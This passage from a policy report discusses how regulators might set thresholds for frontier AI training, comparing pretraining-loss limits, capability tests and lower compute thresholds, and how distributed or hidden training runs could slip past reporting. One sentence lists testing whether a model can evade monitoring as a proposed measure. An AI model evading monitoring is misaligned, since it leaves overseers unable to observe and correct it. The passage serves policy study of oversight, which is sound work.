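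Choosing the test is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers limit themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. They would agree on a level and not go beyond it until they could better understand and monitor AI. Loss is a property of the model, so training at several sites wouldn't get around such a limit. Kaplan objects that the limit ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Radar Digital gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did better than the company's o3 on pretraining loss but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might add risks of its own. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what the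 finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does.

The bigger gap in testing is that it depends on developers submitting their models. A developer that hides a training run won't volunteer the model for a test, and copies may be in four countries by the time anyone learns what it can do. A regulator needs an earlier sign that a model is worth testing, and planned compute is the most obvious one. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes using compute as this first filter, with test results then helping to decide which precautions are appropriate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise says that compute shouldn't be used alone, but it counts the possibility of outsiders checking the figure as an advantage.

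If a volunteer network publishes its model, a regulator can download and test it without anyone's permission. But the regulator may find no developer to impose duties on, and it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Much lower limits

The simplest response to both problems is to lower the threshold. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the four-country run would have to be split into more than two hundred parts for each part to fall below it. The lower limit would also cover frontier models trained with relatively little compute.

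A lower threshold would impose duties on many more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and a threshold of 10^24 would cover even more. Epoch AI, which made a similar projection, notes that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exclude the more efficient models again.

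This is already a political issue in Washington. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection would be reasonable if the bill lacked the financial limits in Anthropic's June framework, but with them a start-up would have to become very large before it was covered.

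His objection is strongest when passing the threshold brings expensive duties. If a developer at 10^24 FLOP only had to file a short notice of its planned compute, sites and partners, the burden would be small. The regulator could then require tests for the models that looked most capable, and reserve outside audits for large companies or models that did badly in the tests. If each operator filed a notice, the four countries could also compare them before the run began.

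Even a low threshold becomes less effective over time. At the sixfold rate, a run just below 10^24 FLOP would in about three years match what the four-country run produces now, and volunteer networks are already close to that size. Some capable models will probably come from people not covered by any reporting duty. In its framework, Anthropic therefore also asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, wherever the capability comes from, and notes that the necessary surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build.
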